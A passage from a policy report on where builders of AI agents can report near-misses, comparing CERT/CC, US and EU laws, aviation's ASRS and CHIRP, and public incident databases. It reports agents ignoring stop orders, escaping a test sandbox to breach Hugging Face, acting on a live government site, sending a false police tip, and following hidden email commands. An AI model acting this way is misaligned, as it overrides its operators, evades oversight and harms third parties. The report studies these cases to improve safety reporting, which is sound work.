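A coordinator such as CERT/CC can alert other companies to a problem and publish advice, but the companies may not respond. In one of its published AI cases, Keegan Parr reported that Retell AI, which sells an API for building human-sounding telephone agents, gave those agents too much freedom and too few guardrails. Someone with little technical skill could use them to make large numbers of convincing scam calls. CERT/CC notified Retell AI on August 29, 2025, and four other voice-agent companies in late September. It published its notice on November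 24, 87 days after first contacting Retell AI, without a statement from any of the five companies. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025) advises developers to limit what agents can do and to require human approval for high-risk or high-volume tasks.

Parr complained of excessive permissions rather than a coding error, so CERT/CC will at least sometimes treat an agent's permissions as a security matter. That is encouraging for the builder in case D, whose agent could submit payments without asking. The remedy in case D is also human approval. But Parr could describe an attacker who would exploit the weakness, and the builder in case D may have no attacker to describe.

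The notice probably did little to get the products changed. It describes Retell AI's product in some detail but gives almost no specifics about the other four companies' products, so their customers cannot tell how badly the problem affects them. OpenAI made the models that Retell AI used, but CERT/CC does not list it among the vendors it notified. Leaving OpenAI out may have been the right choice, since Retell AI decided what its agents could do, but it means the public record does not include the view of the only company that could have changed the models.

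AI reports have since become easier to send to CERT/CC. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Carnegie Mellon University describes how it connected VINCE to FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues proposed. Anyone can fill in the form and choose to send it to CERT/CC. CERT/CC's analysts review the report with the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. They can also assign CVE identifiers.

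Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project, argues that a person who spots a problem in one system is not checking whether other vendors share the weakness. In case A, for example, other products may also lose an instruction to wait, because plenty of agent software summarises long conversations. Yue had no reason to test them. Most builders would report only to OpenClaw, leaving the other makers to discover the problem themselves, whereas a coordinator could send one description to every maker and ask each to check.

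### When the vendor is one volunteer, or nobody

Coordination requires someone who can receive a report and act on it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) says that many vendors cannot, often because they are small or new. It compares their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger. Many agent projects are small and new, and some have a single maintainer working in the evenings. That maintainer may not know that anyone uses the software for serious work until a university response team sets a 45-day deadline.

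Even well-organised open-source projects are struggling. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 post to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. In the same discussion, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups were now reporting the same flaw within a single embargo period. Another participant was tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

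The argument for dropping embargoes is weaker for many near-misses. Researchers find the same flaws because they point similar models at the same public code, but a builder who watches an agent go wrong in a private inbox has seen something that others may not find for months. The exception is the version of case D in which an email contains a hidden command. The attacker already knows the trick, so secrecy mainly keeps it from other people who might receive the same email.

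A coordinator handling a report about an open-weight model may have nobody to contact. CERT/CC met an early form of this problem when it published a notice about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Carefully altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC asked whom it should contact. Another paper from the inventors of gradient descent would not fix anyone's product, and CERT/CC had no way to identify all the developers who used the method and could make changes.

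A builder whose open-weight model came from an unknown uploader has a smaller version of this problem. CERT/CC could still publish a warning, which might be worthwhile because the makers of agent software can add an approval step without changing the model. But CERT/CC would have to persuade them that they are responsible for dealing with the hazard. They may answer, with some justification, that the fault is in the model if it pays bills without being asked.

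CISA, which funds the CVE programme, also sponsors CERT/CC's notices and runs an incident form. Reports to CERT/CC must concern a flaw in a product, ideally one that someone can fix. CISA's form is for computer-security incidents, so it starts with the affected systems and the people who run them. A builder could reasonably use the form if an agent followed an attacker's hidden command, but would struggle to identify a security incident if the agent misread an ordinary bill.

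CISA used a broader definition of an AI incident for an exercise with more than 50 government and industry experts. According to SecurityWeek, the definition covered events that "actually or imminently jeopardize" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. An event also had to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and require intervention. Case A arguably meets that definition, since Yue intervened to save her mail. But CISA wrote it for the exercise, and the staff who read the form may not apply it.

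### Who has a legal duty to report

Few countries have a settled system for AI incident reports. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Three laws that do require reports place the duty on companies:

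| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |

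The European and Californian deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues, and New York's from IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under the Act, a serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026. However, it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to no later than December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect for some time.

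The Act exempts individuals from the duties of a "deployer", its term for someone who uses an AI system, when the use is purely personal and non-professional, but not from the duties of a provider, who develops a system and supplies it under their own name. So a person who runs an agent at home to sort bills has no duty to report. A hobbyist who publishes an agent could be a provider, but Article 73 would apply only if the agent were high-risk and on the EU market. A tool for ranking job applicants might qualify, but a home assistant almost never would.

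A builder can still write to the authorities. The Act also lets any person complain to a market surveillance authority, the national office that enforces product rules, about a suspected breach of the Act. But a near-miss is not in itself a breach, so the builder would have to identify a rule that somebody broke.

The American laws exclude builders even more clearly. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A home graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 30,000 years to train one from scratch.

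### The public forms in California and New York

Members of the public may nevertheless report a "critical safety incident". California's Office of Emergency Services already runs a portal where they and developers can submit these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to IRMI, the New York reporting mechanism must include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. California's statute lists the same four.

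These forms are short enough for an amateur to complete in ten minutes, which is an advantage over OpenClaw's eight required items. But they omit almost everything an investigator would need, including the agent software, the permissions, the trace and the model version. The item about internal use makes sense for a company that tests unreleased models but not for someone at home.

The item about reasons is harder to get past. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event has to fit at least one of four categories:

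- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke the deception do not count.

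California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The possible causes it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". That description fits case A quite well, because the agent ignored Yue's three orders to stop, but the damage was perhaps some deleted mail. Even a disaster might not count if the agent software was to blame, because the law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software when the model did not materially contribute to it.

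None of the four cases meets the definition, even on a generous reading, because none involved an injury or showed a model deceiving its developer. In case B a gym member lost a place in a queue, and the agent told Bird openly what it had done. In case C the operator, who kept switching between model makers, hid something from them, but the agent published its attack for anyone to read. In case D nothing happened, and many open-weight models are probably too small to be frontier models.

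California's threshold for mandatory reporting is so high that it excluded one of the most serious agent failures of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, apparently without being told to. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

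Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar though more tentative view soon after the breach. Because nobody was hurt, only the deception category was left. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, but they may just have used every means available to solve the task. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. Their main objection is that a developer may need to investigate an event to tell whether it meets these conditions, when a report is meant to start that investigation. The objection is stronger for a builder, who cannot find out what a model's maker was monitoring or whether the model deceived its maker.

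A builder can still send a report that falls below the threshold, since these definitions limit what developers must report, and a mistaken tip sent in good faith isn't punished the way a missed deadline is. But the office has little reason to act on it. CounselStack reproduces the California rule, under which the office "shall review" developers' reports and "may review" those from the public. New York's rule is the same. New York must also publish an annual summary from 2028, but only of incidents that its office has reviewed, so the summary won't count a builder's report that nobody opens.

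The public will not see the reports themselves. New York exempts them from its freedom-of-information law, and California's transparency measures also don't give the public full visibility, according to CalMatters (2025). Secrecy may make nervous people more willing to report, but other owners of the same agent learn nothing from a report unless the office decides to pass on a warning.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's voluntary route

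The most promising government route for reporting near-misses is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), rather than the AI Act. The CRA sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include both devices and software. *Article 15 Voluntary reporting* (European Union, 2024) allows any individual or legal entity to report a vulnerability, an incident affecting a product's security, or a near-miss that could have become such an incident. Reports can go to a national CSIRT or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A later article of the same law says that reporting alone does not increase the reporter's liability (European Union, 2024).

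The law therefore names near-misses explicitly, which neither California nor New York does, and accepts reports of them from individuals. However, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, explains that the EU's reporting platform opened on September 11 for manufacturers only. They must give early warning of a severe incident or a vulnerability that attackers are using within 24 hours, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The document says voluntary reporting will come "in a future phase", but it gives no date. Most of the CRA starts to apply on December 11, 2027, and voluntary reporting through the platform may have to wait until then. In the meantime, a builder in Europe can write to a national team such as CIRCL under its ordinary disclosure policy.

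Whether an agent counts as a covered product depends on where it runs and how people obtain it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, software is a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, but not if it runs remotely and they only access it. OpenClaw on a Mac mini fits the first description. Claude Opus 4.6, reached through an API, appears not to, and neither does the gym's booking service in case B if members use it only through a website.

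The other condition is commercial supply. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that freely available open-source software is generally outside the CRA unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity. This probably excludes many volunteer agent projects, including a good share of those that builders use. A company that sells a packaged version of the same software would be covered. An agent that a hobbyist wrote and never supplied to anyone is not on the market. An open-weight model downloaded for home use is harder to classify, because it is a file that other software runs, and its maker may have released it to promote a paid service or only for research.

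If the software is covered, the definition of an incident is fairly broad. ENISA quotes it as an event that negatively affects, or could negatively affect, a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. The definition doesn't require an attacker. Case A fits it better than it fits a CVE record, because the software dropped an instruction that protected Yue's mail, and so she was losing access to messages. Case D could also qualify if the software was supposed to block unapproved payments and failed, but not if the builder had switched approval off. Case C would not qualify, because the agent published an insulting article without weakening the protection of any data.

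A CSIRT might still read the definition more narrowly and exclude an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, because its staff mostly deal with intrusions. Builders won't know until the first of them report such a case.

### The US federal process of October 2026

The US government has recently begun to build a reporting system that includes near-misses, but only for AI laboratories. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of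 designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and the next day NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

Hoefer explains that the three agencies use the term "control incident" when an agent, on its own initiative, does something significant that undermines the restrictions or human oversight its operator set up. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The practices call for preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agent did and finding the root cause, and they provide channels for sharing both kinds of event with the agencies.

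These definitions suit agents better than anything in the state laws. Case A would have been a control incident if it had happened during a laboratory's evaluation, because Yue had told the agent to wait for approval, but it acted without waiting and ignored her orders to stop. The misread bill in case D looks like a near-miss if the builder had limited the agent to listing bills. Cases B and C are less clear, because Bird had apparently not forbidden the agent to test a cancellation, and the operator in case C had encouraged the agent to act without asking.

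But the process leaves out almost everyone this report concerns. The practices are for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents, and Michael's process is for laboratories. Hoefer does not describe a form or address that someone running a finished agent at home could use. The definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused primarily by an adversary, for example through a hidden command. That distinction is useful for research into why models misbehave, but a builder cannot apply it when the trace is ambiguous. In case D, the failed payment could be a control near-miss or an ordinary attack, depending on what was in an email.

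The federal process also relies on the laboratory to notice its own failures. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police received the tip the day it was sent and could have asked about it two months earlier, but only if they had known that an AI agent sent it and whom to ask.

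## Confidential reporting in aviation, and how hobby drone pilots use it

The best-known system for reporting near-misses exists because one airline did not share a near-miss outside the company. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was diverting to Dulles airport, near Washington, because heavy snow had stopped landings at its original destination. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles out and gave no altitude restriction. They took the clearance as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. On the way down, the captain noticed that the approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided the clearance overrode it. The plane hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

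Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance, descended to 1,800 feet at about the same distance and landed safely. According to *Boeing 727-231*, a review of the crash by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, the United pilots realised their mistake after landing and told their airline. The airline spoke to the control tower at Dulles and warned its own pilots in a notice, which pilots at other airlines had no way to see. It decided not to send the FAA any recommendations. The review concludes that the crash might not have happened if the information had been shared more widely.

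More reporting might not have been enough, however. The crash investigators also criticised the FAA for failing to clear up confusion over air traffic terms, although it had known about the problem for several years.

The FAA agreed to fund the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA began taking reports in April 1976. It received about 400 a month at first, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports, was generally getting more than 10,000 a month, and had issued over 8,150 safety alerts (NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026)).

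### How ASRS handles a report

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers "or any other person" to describe an actual or potential safety problem. NASA has separate forms for the main groups, on paper and online, and organisations can forward copies of reports from their own internal systems.

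NASA's *UAS Safety Reporting* describes the three parts of the drone form (UAS, or unmanned aircraft systems, is the official term for drones). Reporters give their name, address and phone number on the identification strip. The next part covers the circumstances, such as the weather, location and equipment, and reporters may skip questions that do not apply. In the last part, they explain in their own words what happened, why they think it happened and how others could prevent it. NASA also shows them examples of a report with too little information and an excellent one.

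Two analysts screen each report within three working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (2018). They refer reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator. They leave the names in both kinds of report. They also quickly pass on reports of urgent hazards, but remove the names first.

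An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip and mails it back, keeping no copy unless the report describes a crime or an accident. A report is therefore confidential while the analysts work on it and anonymous afterwards, when even NASA can't tell who sent it. The analysts also delete other people's names and make dates, times and places less specific, and they merge reports about the same event. The FAA's circular states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

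If a report describes a hazard that someone could remove, such as a misleading chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. ASRS cannot order anyone to act, according to NASA's *Program Outputs*. In February 2026, ASRS issued 36 alerts, including 13 about airports and 8 about air traffic control. It received 8,846 reports that month, or about 250 for each alert.

Fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. More people read the monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, which prints excerpts with commentary and gets over 1.5 million reads a year. Most reports are unverified, which limits what anyone can conclude from counting them.

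NASA credits ASRS with contributing considerably to several safety measures, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

Reporters get two separate protections. A federal regulation, section 91.25, bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, in an enforcement action, except for information about crimes and accidents. But the FAA may still learn about the same event from another source, such as a controller, and open a case. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

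- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- no earlier FAA enforcement action found that the person had broken the rules within the previous five years; and
- the person proves that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip is the proof. Since NASA keeps no copy, a pilot who loses it may be unable to claim the waiver.

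Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical use of confidential reporting in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, so he thought he was cleared into busy airspace when the controller had told him to remain clear. He flew through a corner of it without consequence, but the same garbled instruction could have led to a collision on another day. He reported the event because NASA had no enforcement power over him, his identity was protected and he would get limited immunity.

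### What drone pilots report

Hobby drone pilots are probably the closest precedent for independent builders. They buy or assemble a complicated machine, often fly it alone, and usually have no safety department. AOPA's *Safety reports by drone pilots encouraged* explains that most drones are uncertified, so their makers do not have to give the FAA reliability data, and ASRS is the only way to alert other users to equipment problems.

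NASA introduced a drone reporting form in April 2021. Hooey's *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems* counts 692 drone-related reports up to the end of June 2024. Drone operators sent 340 of them, and most of the rest came from the crews of airliners and other crewed aircraft. Of the 265 records NASA had fully processed by then, 51 percent came from commercial operators, 25 percent from recreational flyers and 17 percent from government.

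If the processed records are typical of all 340, recreational flyers sent about 85 reports in 3.2 years:

340 × 0.25 = 85 reports

85 ÷ 3.2 years ≈ 27 reports a year

27 ÷ 388 thousand registered recreational drones ≈ 0.07 reports per thousand drones a year

That is roughly one report a year for every 15,000 drones. This assumes that the number of registered drones stayed near its October 2024 level throughout. It also counts drones rather than people, and many of them may rarely fly. But even if hobbyists had sent all 340 reports, the rate would be only about 0.27 per thousand.

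Crews in general aviation, which includes most private flying, report far more often than recreational drone flyers. They sent 21.4 percent of the 65,656 reports that ASRS received in 2020, or about 14,000 (NASA, 2021). Assuming there are half a million of them, the round figure used in the table, their reporting rate per person is about 400 times as high.

| Group | Reports a year | Size of group | Reports per thousand a year |
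|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational drones | 27 | 388,000 registered | 0.07 |
| Commercial drones | 54 | 397,000 registered | 0.14 |
| General aviation pilots | 14,000 | 500,000 (assumed) | 28 |

On that assumption, private pilots report about 400 times as often as hobby drone flyers. Some of the gap is reasonable, since private pilots make more dangerous mistakes, have more rules to break, and are often in contact with a controller. The normal gap may be larger, because the pandemic reduced flying in 2020.

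The reports are useful. Of the 259 drone reports that named a type of event, 102 involved a drone flying into or out of airspace where it should not have been, 29 involved an equipment problem, and 19 involved a drone that flew away. One pilot broke the 400-foot height limit because the drone displayed its altitude in metres. Another believed that a drone under 250 grams needed no airspace authorisation, but its weight exempted it only from registration. A model-aeroplane owner reported that the aircraft veered hard to the right, did not respond to any attempt to correct it, and crashed. The owner said another of the same model had already crashed soon after take-off.

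ASRS also issued an alert bulletin after several pilots of crop-spraying planes reported near-collisions with drones that were spraying neighbouring fields. All three reports quoted in the bulletin came from pilots of crewed aircraft, which suggests that a channel for agent near-misses should also take reports from people who encounter somebody else's agent, like the gym member in case B or Shambaugh in case C.

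### Britain's CHIRP and the forgotten drone

CHIRP, a British charitable trust, takes confidential reports from people in aviation and shipping. It had opened a drone programme by October 2019. It expected leisure flyers to need more help than professionals, because they might know nothing about aviation or reporting, and it saw its role as guiding and educating them. *CHIRP*, an announcement on the website of the drone association ARPAS-UK, suggests that leisure flyers might write for reassurance or guidance, to tell someone about something that is bothering them, or to share an experience with others.

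CHIRP requires reporters to give an email address, partly to keep out bots. It does not normally act on anonymous reports because it cannot validate them. It removes identifying details before it takes a report further, consults the reporter at each step and deletes their personal details when it finishes. An advisory board comments on the reports, and CHIRP publishes the reports and comments in a newsletter.

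CHIRP's June issue, *Automated flight programmes need extra planning* (2026), includes a report titled "I forgot my Drone was in the Sky". The pilot had sent up a drone at night to film fireworks, switched off the controller after the last one and started chatting to a neighbour. The pilot saw white lights coming down nearby, took them for someone else's drone, and thought it lucky that it had not been there earlier. About 15 minutes after switching off the controller, the pilot remembered the drone. It was lying half on the kerb, undamaged, and seemed to have clipped a parked car.

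The board thanked the pilot for an "open and honest report" and advised against flying a drone and lighting fireworks at the same time. It pointed out that the law requires pilots to keep a drone in sight. The drone had not flown home when it lost its signal, and the board suggested that the pilot may have set it to hover instead, a setting any owner can check before flying. With that setting, the drone would have stayed in the air until the battery ran low and then landed where it was.

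CHIRP seems to get very few such reports, judging by its numbering. The three new reports in the June 2026 newsletter are numbered 0039 to 0041, which would mean about six a year since 2019. It may have received others that it did not number.

### The case for copying aviation

In 2023, Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a system for reporting AI near-misses in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which do not prevent incidents, whereas near-misses can show how somebody stopped a serious incident. He wanted developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to report, and suggested aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach as a guide.

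Near-misses also provide more data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. If the proportions are similar for AI agents, a system that accepts only reports of major harm will miss nearly all incidents.

Other proposals borrow parts of the aviation model. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU's AI rules should separate reporting from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation does. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for agents, cites the EU's aviation law, which makes some reports compulsory but protects the people who send them.

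These papers were written mainly with companies in mind, as was the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which invited comments on a scheme for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Accascina supports the scheme but objects that it has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the outcome. He also wants the lessons to be public by default, because anyone with a model and a computer can build AI systems, and people outside the scheme would otherwise repeat mistakes that its members already understand.

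Wei and Heim are more doubtful about copying ASRS. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies compete hard and may not want to share information either. These concerns matter less for independent builders, who can report without a company's permission, but a channel would still need companies to act on its alerts.

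### Would it work for hobbyists?

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has a good reason to write to NASA before the FAA calls. Someone whose home-run agent nearly paid a stranger has less reason to report it, because they hold no licence, so there is no suspension to waive, and they are unlikely to get caught. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see what is happening without a report, while an AI oversight body would depend on what AI companies chose to tell it.

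Drone reporting partly supports this objection. Recreational flyers can claim the FAA's waiver but hardly ever report, and some of those who do report have a licence to protect. Eighty percent of the processed records came from people with the FAA's certificate for commercial drone flying, but commercial and government operators accounted for only 68 percent. Even if all of those operators and everyone whose category Hooey does not give held the certificate, at least about one in five of the recreational reporters must have held it.

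But licences do not explain most of the gap between hobbyists and private pilots. Commercial drone pilots need a certificate, can lose it and may depend on it for their income, yet they report only about twice as often per registered drone as hobbyists. Commercial pilots probably fly each drone more, so the difference per flight may be smaller. This suggests to us that immunity alone would not bring in many reports from builders.

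Some people report without any prospect of immunity. The pilot with the fireworks wrote to CHIRP, which has no executive authority and so cannot waive a penalty. Others report because they want to know why their equipment failed. A channel for builders could offer an explanation and some advice, along with whatever legal protection it can arrange. The small number of reports to CHIRP suggests that such a channel would attract few people, at least at first.

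Builders also lack the training and professional culture that teach pilots to report. Accascina knew what ASRS was and that filing promptly would protect him. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Ordinary consumers behave differently from pilots. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, only 10 percent of those who reported a problem with a product told a government agency, and 26 percent told the manufacturer. Far more, 81 percent, told the retailer or service provider, but many builders of open-source agents have no retailer to tell.

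This seems to us the most serious objection, and the drone figures do little to weaken it. NASA's drone newsletter had 1,102 email subscribers in October 2024, when there were 388,000 registered recreational drones. Its drone reporting page got 14,486 hits in 2023, but ASRS received only 208 drone-related reports that year, many from people who were not flying drones. Most of the page's visitors may have had nothing to report. Reporting is at least increasing, from 180 reports in 2022 to 208 in 2023 and 137 in the first half of 2024.

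Lack of training matters less once someone has decided to write a report. An expert would not have confused metres with feet, so an expert's report would not have revealed that the display could mislead people. An analyst who can phone the reporter can also ask for any missing details. OpenClaw's maintainers, by contrast, expect the reporter to identify the faulty component and suggest a fix.

Another objection is that AI systems are too varied for aviation's methods. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, contrasts aviation accidents, which share a well-defined setting, with intelligent systems, which people can apply in any setting. AI also changes quickly, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives this as one reason analogies with aviation are imperfect. An agent's owner may change its model before several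 people have reported the same fault.

Drones also vary widely. The 340 reports from operators covered 59 makes and models, an average of fewer than six reports each, too few to reveal a fault in most of them. Yet equipment and software mattered, since 161 of the 275 people who named a contributing factor chose the category that includes them.

CHIRP's January newsletter, *Short Notice Temporary Danger Areas* (2026), shows that a report can help other pilots even when nobody knows the cause. A DJI Mini 5, then a very recent model, lost contact with its controller near the Angel of the North, a large metal sculpture, and disappeared. The drone had recorded flight data at millisecond intervals, but the manufacturer could not determine whether the pilot or the drone was at fault. CHIRP's board suggested that the sculpture's wings might have blocked the signal, that the drone might have taken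 off before it had a satellite fix and so been unable to fly home, or that a later software update might fix a manufacturing fault. The board could not prove any of these, but other pilots can check for the first two.

Advice of that kind can outlast a particular model. "Find out what your drone does when it loses its signal" applies to every make, and a warning that long conversations can push out safety instructions would apply to every agent. But for a fault in one version of one model, builders would need to file reports quickly, before that version disappears, and in much larger numbers than drone pilots do.

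None of the four cases could go to ASRS itself, but a version for AI agents would suit some of them. Case A fits well because Yue made an honest mistake and her account would help other owners. An analyst could have asked her which proactive instructions were still in the agent's files, then alerted OpenClaw and the makers of similar software.

Case B is harder if the copy keeps the rule on crimes and accidents. The agent cancelled a stranger's booking, which might be an offence in some places even if Bird did not intend it. The analysts might then have to pass on his report with his name attached, in which case someone in his position would be better off not reporting.

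The operator in case C came forward only anonymously. A confidential channel might have obtained the operator's phone number and been able to ask for the agent's full logs before removing the name from the file. But a waiver like the FAA's covers only inadvertent violations, and this operator had told the agent not to back down. Shambaugh could also have reported, as did a cyclist in CHIRP's June newsletter whose helmet was damaged when somebody else's drone flew into it.

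Case D resembles the lost drone near the sculpture because the builder has a record of the event but cannot tell what caused it. Nobody was hurt, and the builder has little to confess. A single report would not show whether an email contained a hidden command, but if several builders reported the same unrequested payment after receiving similar emails, an analyst who read all the reports might notice the pattern.

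## Public AI incident databases, published accounts and social media

There is no ASRS for AI agents, but several organisations keep public catalogues of AI failures, and many people post accounts of what their agent did. Most of the catalogues are open to everyone in principle, but nearly all depend on somebody having already written about the event.

### The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a form for submitting reports and to a view for reviewing submissions. Editors decide which reports to admit. They have no fixed definition of AI or harm and, according to the AI Incident Database, apply a "growing rule set" kept in a guide for editors.

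In the AI Incident Database guide, a report is a piece of evidence, such as a news story, and an incident is the database's own numbered summary of the event. If a second newspaper covers the same event, the editors usually add its story to the existing incident. The guide also has a field for a "harmed / nearly harmed party", since the database's definition of an incident includes near-misses.

These rules don't plainly exclude a builder's own blog post as evidence, but in practice the editors seem to rely on the press and officials. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1697. The five incidents featured on the front page, AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, came from four news outlets and a district attorney's office. Two were about police officers who tracked women with licence-plate readers. The others were about sexual deepfakes,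 a knife attack that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and a false claim of drug use in a patient's medical record. All five involved harm that had already happened. One was based on a television station's story from October 2022 and took almost four years to reach the front page.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has well over a thousand entries. Its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, covers "actual or potential" impacts but requires links to "high quality, trusted" news, research or investigations. A builder who has told nobody about a near-miss will have nothing to link to. A post on the builder's own blog might pass as analysis, but an editor could reasonably decide it isn't trusted.

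### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 17,991 incidents and hazards at the start of October 2026, but builders cannot report to it. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an open submission process is still in development. For now, software fills the monitor from the news:

1. A company called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
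2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models repeat this for the individual articles. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes theirs.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles, and checks whether the monitor already has the event.

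The software runs daily on events that are one to four days old, so it will probably log an article published after that as a separate event. The OECD does not verify the articles.

The OECD uses "hazard" for any event that could plausibly lead to harm, so its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* could include a near-miss if a journalist wrote about it. Few of the entries look like near-misses, though. The monitor's software classed nine of sixteen entries dated September 29, 2026 as hazards. They included Anthropic's warning to investors about catastrophic risk, a consultancy's forecast that 11 million American workers would have to change occupation, and a bank's opinion that Meta's Muse agent could take business from Apple. Two more described models that misbehaved in controlled tests. The closest to a near-miss in ordinary use was a false match by facial recognition cameras at London railway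 stations, and none came from a person running an agent at home.

### AVID, MITRE and the newer agent catalogues

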